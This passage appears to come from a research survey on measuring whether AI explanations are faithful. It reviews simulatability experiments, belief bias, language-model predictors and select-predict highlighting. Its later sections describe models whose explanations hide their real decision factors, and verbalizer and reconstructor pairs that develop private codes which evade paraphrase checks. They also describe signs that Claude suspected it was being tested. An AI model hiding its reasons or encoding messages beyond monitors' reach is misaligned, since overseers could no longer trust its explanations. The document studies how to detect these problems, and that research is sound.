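To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers took questions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had answered correctly and made the model justify the opposite answer. Precision was 38.2% for these forced explanations and 83.4% for normal ones, so the measure can detect gross misdescription. This is an easy case, though, because the forced explanations supported answers the model had not given, while most unfaithful explanations support the answer it did give.

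In the main experiment, people who read normal explanations predicted the model's answers correctly 77% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it wrote its explanation before or after the answer. Guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions. Chen and colleagues had no group that made predictions without explanations, so nobody can tell how much of the accuracy above 50% came from the explanations and how much from knowing the model's original answer and what a sensible model would say next.

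They also asked people how plausible each explanation was. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012 on one standard measure and 0.021 on another. Careless rating probably doesn't explain this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388 and 0.376. Convincing explanations were no better than unconvincing ones at helping people predict the model. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to ratings, but their rule, read broadly, would forbid researchers from collecting this evidence.

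Participants' judgements were noisy because people interpreted the same explanation differently. In one example, the model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and people about 80. Some participants thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, since the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

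To reduce such differences, Chen and colleagues told people to judge what followed logically from the explanation and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Agreement between two people was still only 0.504 on Cohen's kappa. GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well, at 0.486. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly better (0.296) than people agreed with each other (0.265), and the researchers used GPT-4 instead of people.

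### Longer outputs and a missing baseline

A yes-or-no answer is easy to mark, but most people now use language models to produce longer text, and nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, adapted the measure to news summaries and medical suggestions. They broke each explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event". Annotators checked whether a new article contained something matching every point. If it did, they checked which of those points also appeared in the model's summary of the article. Precision was the share of points that appeared in the summary.

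Precision was 0.81 for summaries and 0.51 for medical suggestions when the explanation was written before the output, and 0.89 and 0.59 when it was written afterwards. The medical figures are less reliable because the language model used to break up the explanations did so correctly in only 57% of medical cases, compared with 96% for news. Medical advice also depends on details. Someone with chest pain who adds that they have started taking a caffeine supplement should get different advice, so an explanation of the first answer may not cover the second.

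Annotators using this method saw the model's new output and ticked off points in it, so they were comparing texts rather than predicting what the model would do. The method also has no baseline for what readers would expect without an explanation. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, so the high scores for news may reflect what summaries usually contain more than what the explanations revealed about the model.

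Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, returned to yes-or-no questions and added the baseline that Chen and colleagues lacked. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds such a baseline into a score called normalized simulatability gain.

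The accuracy of Hong and Roth's volunteers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance in a study of this size. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations made almost no difference on follow-up questions written by language models, the kind used in the earlier study. The two studies are not fully comparable, because Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess even when the explanation was irrelevant to the question. But the result suggests that a precision of 80% can look far more impressive than it is.

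The volunteers' written reasons show how a convincing explanation can mislead people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but it did not. Hong and Roth report that in such cases people sometimes abandoned a correct prediction for a wrong one. Plausibility still influences people in this kind of test, but here it counted against the explanation because it led them to predict wrongly.

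### Models that behave as people expect

Plausibility can also raise a score if the model happens to behave as people expect. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) traces this to *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument with cats in place of birds, although both are valid. Participants in a prediction test may likewise give the answer they find believable, whatever the explanation implies.

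González and colleagues tested this with two models that answered questions by picking out words from a passage. One was fairly accurate, and the other was trained to find the last word of the question and return its first occurrence in the passage. Participants saw the correct response after each prediction, so they had a chance to learn this rule.

Without explanations, people predicted the odd model's answer 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time. The researchers then compared two ways of highlighting the ten most important words. *Gradients* measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word, and *integrated gradients* add up this sensitivity as the input changes step by step from a neutral starting point to the actual text.

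| Share of the model's answers that people predicted | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Odd model | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Integrated gradients did better than the other method on the accurate model but worse on the odd one. A researcher who tested only the accurate model, as most earlier studies had, would have recommended integrated gradients even though it was worse at correcting people's expectations.

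The gains are hard to interpret because participants could see the highlights while they made their predictions. The highlighted words were those that most affected where the model's answer began and ended, so they may often have included the answer. González and colleagues accepted this risk because they thought people who had to remember explanations from a training phase would never learn enough and would rely on their own beliefs instead. Hase and Bansal's students did report that remembering was difficult. But if a test shows the explanation alongside the item, the explanation needs a format that cannot contain the answer.

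A baseline alone does not remove belief bias, as the reversal in the table shows. Balancing right and wrong outputs helps, because it stops the true answer from being a good guess of the model's output. Researchers can also include models that behave unlike people, set the task in an invented world that nobody has beliefs about, and give participants enough time, since hurried people rely more on prior beliefs.

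### What a failed prediction shows

The simplest objection to using people is that they may not understand a perfectly accurate explanation. A complete list of a neural network's weights determines every output it will give. Chen and colleagues point out that such a list is perfectly faithful, yet hardly anyone could predict a single answer from it. Colin and colleagues likewise note that people predict badly both from an accurate explanation they cannot understand and from a clear one that is wrong. A low score therefore does not show whether the explanation was inaccurate or just hard to understand.

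Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used constructed ground truth to measure how often people fail with a correct explanation. Each of 200 participants saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether one particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat-map marked where to look. It covered exactly the right stretch for some participants and was shifted partly to one side for others. The heat-map did not show whether the stretch held a peak or a valley, so participants could look at it during the test without reading off the answer. They also could not rely on beliefs about the subject, because the curves represented nothing.

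| Overlap of the heat-map with the true stretch | Average share of correct predictions | People who named the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

In Baer and colleagues' study, where guessing would score 50%, only 23 of the 51 people shown fully correct heat-maps predicted at least 80% of the model's outputs correctly, and many of the others stayed close to chance. When the heat-maps overlapped the correct ones by 70% or less, nobody scored above 75%. Suppose a researcher thinks a heat-map is equally likely to be fully correct or to have an overlap of 70% or less, and tests it on one person, who scores below 80%. On these figures, there is still about a 35% chance that the heat-map is fully correct, so one person's failure is weak evidence against it. Group averages are more informative, but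 even with about 50 people in each group, the study could not establish whether 85% overlap was worse than 100%.

Participants' sense of understanding was a poor substitute for testing their predictions. At 55% overlap, their predictions were barely better than guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

An explanation can also fail to apply to the test item. Hase and Bansal describe a review that began "A bittersweet film", which the model had labelled positive. Anchor's rule was that the label would probably stay positive as long as "bittersweet" was present. The altered review replaced that word with "teary", and the model's answer changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions made with the various explanations were right. Anchor's rule applied only to texts containing "bittersweet", so it was not false, but it didn't help students predict the model's answer to the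 altered review.

Missing background knowledge can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer by claiming that omnivores can use chopsticks. People know that pigs are omnivores, so they predict that the model will also say pigs can use chopsticks. If the model has wrongly learned that pigs are not omnivores, it may say they can't while following its explanation exactly.

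When people fail to predict a model's output from an explanation, the failure counts strongly against the explanation only if other causes are unlikely. Participants must have understood the explanation, it must clearly imply an output for the new input, and that implication must not depend on facts the model may lack. Researchers can check understanding by giving participants a correct explanation in the same format, from a model built to follow a known rule. If participants predict that model well but the model under study badly, the format is probably not the problem.

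"All birds can fly" meets these conditions for penguins about as well as any explanation could. If the model says penguins cannot fly, the general claim does not describe how it treats birds. But the model might still have used that claim for eagles and made an exception for penguins, so this is stronger evidence against the explanation as a guide to the model's behaviour than as an account of its first answer.

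### What a correct prediction shows

A gain over the baseline, on separate and balanced items, is good evidence that an explanation contains information about the model's behaviour. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, no one reached 80% with a heat-map shifted by 30% or more, but some people did with a shift of 15%. A high score can therefore show only that an explanation is roughly right.

How much a gain proves also depends on the test items. In the Marlow example, the first changed review replaces "latest" with "newest", and both explanations lead to the correct prediction. The false explanation would get full marks on a test with only such changes. The same could happen with unaltered reviews if critics usually called Marlow's films dull. A test can distinguish the two explanations only if it includes reviews in which the name and the adjectives point to different labels. Somebody has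 to think of the rival explanation before writing those reviews.

People may also predict well without understanding the explanation. Of the 23 participants who scored at least 80% with fully correct heat-maps, 12 named the rule the AI used, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of those last 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to describe it, since an abstract curve is hard to put into words. Others may have learned a habit that usually gave the right prediction. Their predictions showed that the heat-maps were useful, but their descriptions of the AI would have been a bad guide to its reasons.

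The most basic limit is that different processes can produce identical outputs, as the two multiplication programs do. Someone told that a program multiplies by repeated addition will predict its answers perfectly even if the program looks them up in a table. So although wrong predictions can count against an explanation's faithfulness, correct ones cannot prove it, which is why Hong and Roth do not treat better predictions as proof.

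Deletion tests have the same limit, so this limit is no reason to exclude people. To tell the two programs apart, a researcher would have to test their internals, for instance by changing the table's entry for 7 × 8 to 54 and checking whether the program then answers 54.

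## Replacing the human predictor with a language model

Prediction tests with people tend to be small. Hase and Bansal's was too small to show clearly which of five methods helped. A computer can make hundreds of thousands of predictions, and if it replaces the participants, nobody has to read an explanation. This would satisfy even the broad reading of the exclusion rule, except that people would still make choices in designing the test. But the rule is meant to keep an explanation's persuasiveness from affecting the result, and whether using a computer achieves that depends on how the computer uses the explanation.

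### Simulated participants

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to replace human participants with a model. Its method, SimEvals, trains a machine-learning model, called an agent, on the information a participant would see, such as a record and its LIME scores, and the right answers. The agent then answers questions about new records, and its accuracy indicates how much the information helps with the task.

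They tried three tasks: predicting a model's output, predicting whether the output would rise if one feature of the record rose, and detecting that a model had learned from faulty data. In the faulty data, the average age of 38 replaced the real age of some high earners. Besides LIME and Anchor, they tested SHAP, another feature attribution method, and GAM, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and so supplies its own importance scores.

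| Task | Information given | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Detect faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
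| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The human figures for the first task come from Hase and Bansal's students. For the other two, the researchers recruited 20 people for each row. When one explanation helped the agent much more than another, it also helped people more. No method was best on all three tasks. LIME was the only useful explanation for the second task but was much less useful than SHAP or GAM for the third.

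The agents were far more accurate than people, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against treating an agent's score as a prediction of human performance. They designed SimEvals to pick out explanations worth testing on people, not to replace those tests.

Baer and colleagues' experiment showed that people may fail with a correct explanation because they do not understand it. An agent can help identify these cases. If an agent scores 100% where people score 67%, the explanation contains the information and people are not extracting all of it.

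But an agent can also extract information in ways that no reader would. For example, it could learn from enough of Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined heat-maps that punctuation signals a wrong answer, and then predict the model perfectly from false explanations. LIME's scores are the weights of a sum that approximates the model's output, so an agent might do well on the first task by adding them up. The agent doesn't interpret the explanation, so it can't be persuaded by it, but for the same reason its success does not show that the explanation is true in the sense a person would understand it.

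### Prediction by language models

A language model can read an explanation as ordinary English. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had already used GPT-4 as a predictor, after finding that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues built a much larger test on this idea. It has four steps:

1. A *reference model* answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it reads a short description of a patient and says whether the patient has heart disease.
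2. The researchers choose a counterfactual input, here the description of another patient in the same data who differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. A second model, the *predictor*, sees the first question, the reference model's answer and the new question. It predicts the reference model's answer to the new question, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. The reference model answers the new question, and the researchers mark both predictions.

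If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ their accuracy with them, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanations produce. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same value. The NSG is negative if the explanations make predictions worse.

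The researchers used existing records because artificial edits can produce impossible cases. When they applied an earlier method to breast cancer records, it changed one patient's age to between 30 and 39 but kept the statement that she had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about such a patient is little evidence of how it would answer about real ones.

A January 2026 study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six sets of 1,000 pairs came from records about health, employment, income and bank marketing, and the seventh consisted of computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

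Explanations improved predictions for every reference model, with an NSG ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, scored lowest. Gemma 3 4B, also fairly small, scored highest, and its explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. A score of 100% was impossible because models do not always answer the same question in the same way. For Qwen 3 32B, which scored 35.6%, the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would have scored only 77.8%.

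The researchers also gave predictors the Qwen 3 models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for the user. The chains were about five times as long as the explanations but helped the predictors less.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the reference model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their count does not exclude cases where the predictors would have been wrong without them.

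GPT-5.2 gave one of these explanations for a case in which a self-driving car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose to continue, explaining that swerving would mean deliberately steering into pedestrians and that keeping to the current path is generally better. In the counterfactual, the women were in the car and the men were on the crossing, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

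The men died in both versions, so a reader would suspect that gender determined the model's answers. The researchers sampled each answer only once, though, so the switch could be chance. Either way, the explanation was a poor guide to what the model would do, because it clearly implied that the car should continue in both versions.

Explanations of these dilemmas were the least useful overall, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes records. For Gemma 3 12B, the figure was −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

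### What the score depends on

An explanation might help a predictor without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had joined recently, while Claude's emphasised her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. When the researchers changed her record to show longer service and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors predicted each model's new answer correctly when given its own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

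Such clear differences were unusual. The GPT-5 models had an NSG of 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes. For the Gemma 3 models the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%, and the gaps for the other three families fell in between. The researchers infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The comparison supports this, but substitutes still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the reference model's workings. The substitutes may often have been true of the reference model too, since models trained on similar text may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. Even so, not all of a 35% NSG can be taken as evidence of self-knowledge.

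Explanations also reduced the predictors' bias towards expecting the answer to change. When the reference model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. An explanation could have had some of this effect just by making the first answer sound settled, whatever reasons it gave.

The predictor's own knowledge also affects the score. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and 84.2% with them, an NSG of about 0.23. Qwen 3 32B went from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 0.34. A better predictor has less to gain from an explanation, and Poché and colleagues warn in their subtitle that language models "can bypass explanations". The five predictors still ranked the reference models similarly, with an agreement of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. The score is therefore more reliable for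 comparing models than for measuring one model's faithfulness in absolute terms.

The choice of counterfactual inputs also affects the score. For Qwen 3 32B, the NSG fell as the limit on how many features could differ in the new record rose from one to three to five. An explanation of one answer may not cover a very different case, where the answer is also more likely to depend on beliefs that the explanation leaves out, like the one about whether pigs are omnivores.

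Mayne and colleagues describe an NSG of 1 as perfect faithfulness. This goes further than their starting principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. An explanation can also help by correcting the observer's mistakes or by describing a different process that leads to the same answers. Poché and colleagues describe simulatability as a measure of usefulness rather than faithfulness to the model's internals, which fits the evidence better. A low or negative score is more informative about faithfulness if the explanation clearly applied to the new question.

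### Whether human judgement comes back

Language models learn from human text, so a model used as the predictor is likely to share many human expectations about what counts as a good reason. Some researchers rely on this similarity. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) justifies using a language model as the predictor by citing evidence that such models can approximate human judgements. This argument still treats human judgement as the standard and uses the model as an inexpensive substitute for a human participant.

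A language model used as the predictor can also be misled, like a human participant. In the employee example, the models believed whichever explanation they read, just as Hong and Roth's volunteer believed that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. If Jacovi and Goldberg's rule barred people from prediction tests because convincing explanations sway them, it would have to bar these models too.

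A language model that believes a false explanation scores lower for it, as a person would. Mayne and colleagues had their predictors infer what each explanation implied, as a human reader might, and checked those inferences against the reference model's behaviour. They did not ask the predictors to rate the explanations, so the case against ratings does not apply. Good style does not guarantee a good score either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, having a language model turn importance scores into fluent prose did not reliably help the predictor, and sentences built from a fixed template were much more helpful.

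Replacing people with a language model makes the test larger and cheaper, but the test still depends just as much on humanlike reading. It also adds a risk, because the predictor and the reference model may share assumptions that people do not. Mayne and colleagues noticed that their Gemma predictor seemed to favour explanations by Gemma models, though they saw no such pattern for OpenAI's models. They used five predictors partly to reduce the effect of this bias. Their experiment had no human predictors, so it does not show how much the same explanations would have helped people.

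### Private codes

The risk is greater when a machine reader's success becomes the goal of training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for chains of thought that help another model predict its behaviour. The trained model might learn to state its real reasons, or it might learn whatever wording works on that reader. If the reader is also being trained, the two can adapt to each other.

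*Natural language autoencoders* train both sides in this way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them as a way to read a language model's internal states. Such a state, or *activation*, is a long list of numbers that the model computes while processing text. One model, the verbalizer, turns the activation $h$ into a few sentences. Another, the reconstructor, sees only those sentences and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, and researchers report their success as

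$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pairs trained on three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the sentences to be readable or true, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop the private code that Šekrst and Geld describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The verbalizer could make each word stand for some direction in activation space instead of its usual meaning, and the reconstructor could learn to decode text that a person would see as gibberish.

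In some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. They dealt with this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The sentences are readable because of these additions, not because of the score.

They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the sentences, shuffling them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information was probably not in the exact wording. But these checks could miss a code based on meaning. If the verbalizer wrote "lamp" whenever a story contained a key, the French translation would still mention a lamp, and the reconstructor might still recover the key.

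*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports codes of this second kind. The texts came from templates with blanks for details, so Dingeto knew which statements about them were true. To test whether the reconstruction depended on a detail, Dingeto changed it to a false alternative and measured the loss. In all five runs of the standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's output. The share of coded details that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true details continued to affect it.

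### What is left for human readers

Dingeto's result weakens the simplest argument for human readers, which is that only a person would notice a private code. A person would notice gibberish but would take a normal word like "lamp" at face value. The independent reconstructor exposed the code without a human reader.

A machine check cannot establish that people understand the text. If an independent reconstructor fails, the original pair probably share a private convention. If it succeeds, both reconstructors may rely on the same patterns, unrelated to what the sentences mean to a person. An explanation is supposed to inform people, so researchers eventually have to check what people learn from it. They can do this on a sample and leave the rest to machines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to decide which descriptions indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested.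 To check the model, two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand, and they agreed with it on 97%.

The reader also needs to stay out of the training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward verbalizers for true claims and penalise them for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the text became vague and hedged, which is a safe way to avoid false claims. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate. Using human graders' verdicts as the reward would probably lead to the same vagueness.

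Bazzani and Mossing also found that reconstruction kept improving after the first fifth of training, while the descriptions became worse at revealing the method behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written. A researcher who tracked only the reconstruction score would have missed this decline.

A person who can read the text still cannot tell whether it is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description of a state as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the second could be false or missing with little effect on the score. Šekrst and Geld want researchers to report the two parts separately and to test the second by altering the state and observing what the model does.

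That test requires someone to first identify the claim in the second part, and often the text contains no such claim. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help a predictor foresee how an edit to the input will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved predictions compared with reading the transcript alone. The natural language autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the descriptions stated that one caused the other, so the predictor had to guess the connection.

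## What readers take an explanation to claim

A highlight leaves even more for the reader to guess, because it contains no sentences. Shanklin and colleagues point out that it can mean that the marked words were enough to produce the answer, or that the answer depended on them. Each of these claims is true or false of the model, but the marked words are neither true nor false until the reader guesses which claim is meant.

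Faithfulness is accuracy about the model, and an explanation can be accurate only if it means something. If a highlight gets its meaning from its readers, an evaluation that excludes them has no claim to check. This is the main conceptual objection to keeping human judgement out.

Soon after proposing the exclusion rule, Jacovi and Goldberg came close to making this objection themselves. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they called the requirement that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete". One of their starting points was a criticism of *neural module networks*, which answer a question by drawing up a plan of named components and then running it. The plan lists exactly what the network runs, but Subramanian and colleagues called such plans unfaithful when a component did not do what its name suggested. For example, if a component named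 "count" really measured how much of a picture was red, every step would run as listed and the plan would still mislead readers.

### Highlights that seem faithful by design

Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is the *select-predict* model, which works in two steps:

1. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of its words.
2. A predictor sees only those words and gives the answer.

If $x$ is the text, the selector $m_s$ produces a highlight $h = m_s(x)$, a list of ones and zeros that records which words to keep. The predictor $m_p$ then produces the answer

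$$m(x) = m_p(h \odot x)$$

where $h \odot x$ is the text with only the highlighted words left in. Researchers accepted these highlights as faithful because the predictor provably saw nothing else. Nobody had to run a deletion test, since the model had already deleted the other words.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe three ways people might use such a highlight. Someone might dispute a decision by arguing that the model ignored an important word. A developer might check whether an error came from using the wrong words or misinterpreting the right ones. Someone who doesn't know the right answer might use the highlight to decide how far to trust the model. A select-predict highlight can fail at all three uses even when the predictor sees only the highlighted words, as intended.

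### Labels hidden in the pattern

Suppose the selector works out the answer itself, then marks words near the start of the text for "positive" and words near the end for "negative". The predictor can then get the answer from the position of the highlight without using the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *Trojan explanation*, one that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. The selector could also signal the answer through the number of commas it marks, or by marking nothing relevant when the answer is a particular default.

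To test whether this could happen in practice, they took three existing select-predict systems: one by Lei and colleagues, one by Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor separately. They then trained another classifier to predict each system's decision from $h$ alone, without any words. The table shows this classifier's accuracy in per cent. Gaps mark cases where training failed.

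| Task | Chance | Lei | Bastings | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Film reviews, full length | 50.0 | 69.1 | | 54.2 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | | 58.4 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Medical trial results | 33.3 | 33.5 | | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup topics | 5.0 | | 9.5 | 11.1 |

The pattern of the highlight therefore contained some information about the decision in almost every case. Jacovi and Goldberg write that the result shows there is no guarantee against a predictor using this pattern, but does not prove that any predictor did.

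The caution is necessary because a pattern can correlate with a decision even when the selector is only marking relevant text. If people who like a product tend to praise it in their first line, and people who dislike it tend to complain at the end, the selector will mark different places in positive and negative reviews. The chance figures also assume that all answers are equally common.

A second experiment, with a better baseline, compared two ways of guessing the decision. One used the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, and the other used the same measures for the full text. Guesses from the highlighted text were better in every case, but only by 0.75 to 6.6 percentage points.

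### A selector that decides first

The selector can also mislead readers without using a code. In an invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. A select-predict model wrongly labels the review negative, mainly because of the word "Iran", which often appeared in negative reviews in its training data. If the review had been about Hawaii, the model would have labelled it positive. But the highlight marks only "disappointed".

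This can happen if developers train the selector to imitate human rationales. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so the selector learns not to mark it. The selector still uses the name to reach its decision, but then passes on a more acceptable word.

The predictor follows the selector's choice because that choice makes the word more informative. Suppose "disappointed" occurs in 100 training reviews, 60 of them negative, since people also write "not disappointed". If the predictor saw the word in all 100 reviews, answering "negative" would be right 60% of the time. But if the selector passes the word on only when it has already classified the review as negative, and is right in 90% of those cases, answering "negative" will also be right 90% of the time.

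The highlight would compare well with a human rationale. It would also satisfy the usual definition of faithfulness for these models, because "disappointed" was the predictor's only input. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a prediction test might not reveal the problem, as it would not if no test review named a different country.

### Causes and purposes

Jacovi and Goldberg use social science to describe what has gone wrong. When people explain behaviour, they give a chain of causes and also attribute a purpose to whoever acted, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that people do this even with animated shapes on a screen. Someone who sees a translation system always translate doctors as male may likewise say that the system believes all doctors are men.

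Readers of a highlight similarly assume that something marked the words for a purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two likely assumptions. The highlight might be a summary, which someone prepares before deciding so that the decision can rest on it. Or it might be evidence, which someone collects afterwards to support a decision. The two imply different claims:

| Claim about the marked words | As evidence | As a summary |
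|---|---|---|
| They support the decision | yes | |
| The model chose them after deciding | yes | |
| They are enough for the decision | yes | yes |
| The model chose them regardless of the decision | | yes |
| The model chose them before deciding | | yes |
| They include everything that informed the decision | | yes |

They then separate two properties. An explanation method is *faithful* if it accurately describes the causes of a decision, and *human-aligned* if the model and the method behave as readers expect for the purpose they have in mind. *Aligned faithfulness* requires both.

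A select-predict model guarantees none of the claims in the table, at least when its selector has learned from the final task. The model's design suggests that the selection is a summary, but the selector can predict the answer before selecting, so that the model predicts, selects and predicts again. A selector with no information about the task could produce a genuine summary, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model that worked this way.

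### Deciding first and checking the evidence

Their remedy, *predict-select-verify*, changes the order of the steps:

1. The predictor reads the full text and gives its answer, $\hat{y} = m_p(x)$.
2. The selector picks a highlight $h$ to support that answer.
3. The system verifies that the predictor gives the same answer from the highlight alone, so that $m_p(h \odot x) = \hat{y}$.

The highlight can no longer influence the answer, so hidden signals from the selector would have no effect on it. The highlight also can't make the model less accurate, as it often did in select-predict models. The system guarantees all three claims that make up the evidence reading.

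These claims are weak, however. Suppose a predictor adds 1 for "interesting", subtracts 0.5 for "disappointed" and 2 for "Iran", and ignores all other words. It answers "negative" whenever the total is below zero. The full review scores −1.5, and "disappointed" alone scores −0.5, so the system can still present "disappointed" as its evidence for a negative answer. Jacovi and Goldberg write that the new order makes a dominant selector impossible, and they are right that the selector no longer controls the answer. But readers could see the same innocuous highlight as before, and those who took it for the whole reason would be just as wrong about the role of "Iran".

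Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that such a highlight need not contain everything the predictor used, and that many different highlights may pass the check. To choose a meaningful one, they use the idea that people usually ask why something happened *rather than* something else. The user names another answer and marks words that seem to support it. If the predictor gives that answer from the marked words, the system finds the smallest addition that restores the original answer.

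In the example, the user might ask why the label was not positive and mark "interesting", which scores 1. Adding "disappointed" leaves the total at 0.5, so the label stays positive. Adding "Iran" brings it to −1. The system would therefore have to reveal "Iran", which the simpler highlight left out.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an automatic version, in which a program picks the starting words. They tried it on a language model that sorted news stories by topic. The model had wrongly labelled a story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology rather than business. When the program removed the headline, the model gave the right label. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought back the wrong label. The researchers consider the manual version more useful. In that version, a person chooses the question and the starting words, but the model's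 behaviour still determines the answer.

### Understandable and unconvincing

Although Jacovi and Goldberg take readers' expectations into account, they firmly reject plausibility as a goal. Trojan explanations are usually implausible, so demanding plausible highlights might seem a good way to prevent them. But they argue that an explainer may want to persuade people, whereas the person receiving an explanation of an AI model wants to understand the decision. When the model is wrong, a highlight designed to convince people turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie.

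Readers can expect an explanation to have a certain meaning without finding that meaning convincing, as the "Iran" example shows. Most people would think "Iran" a terrible reason to call a review negative, but they would still correctly understand from the highlight that the name had counted against the film, and they could object to it. They would find a highlight of "disappointed" much more convincing and would have nothing to object to.

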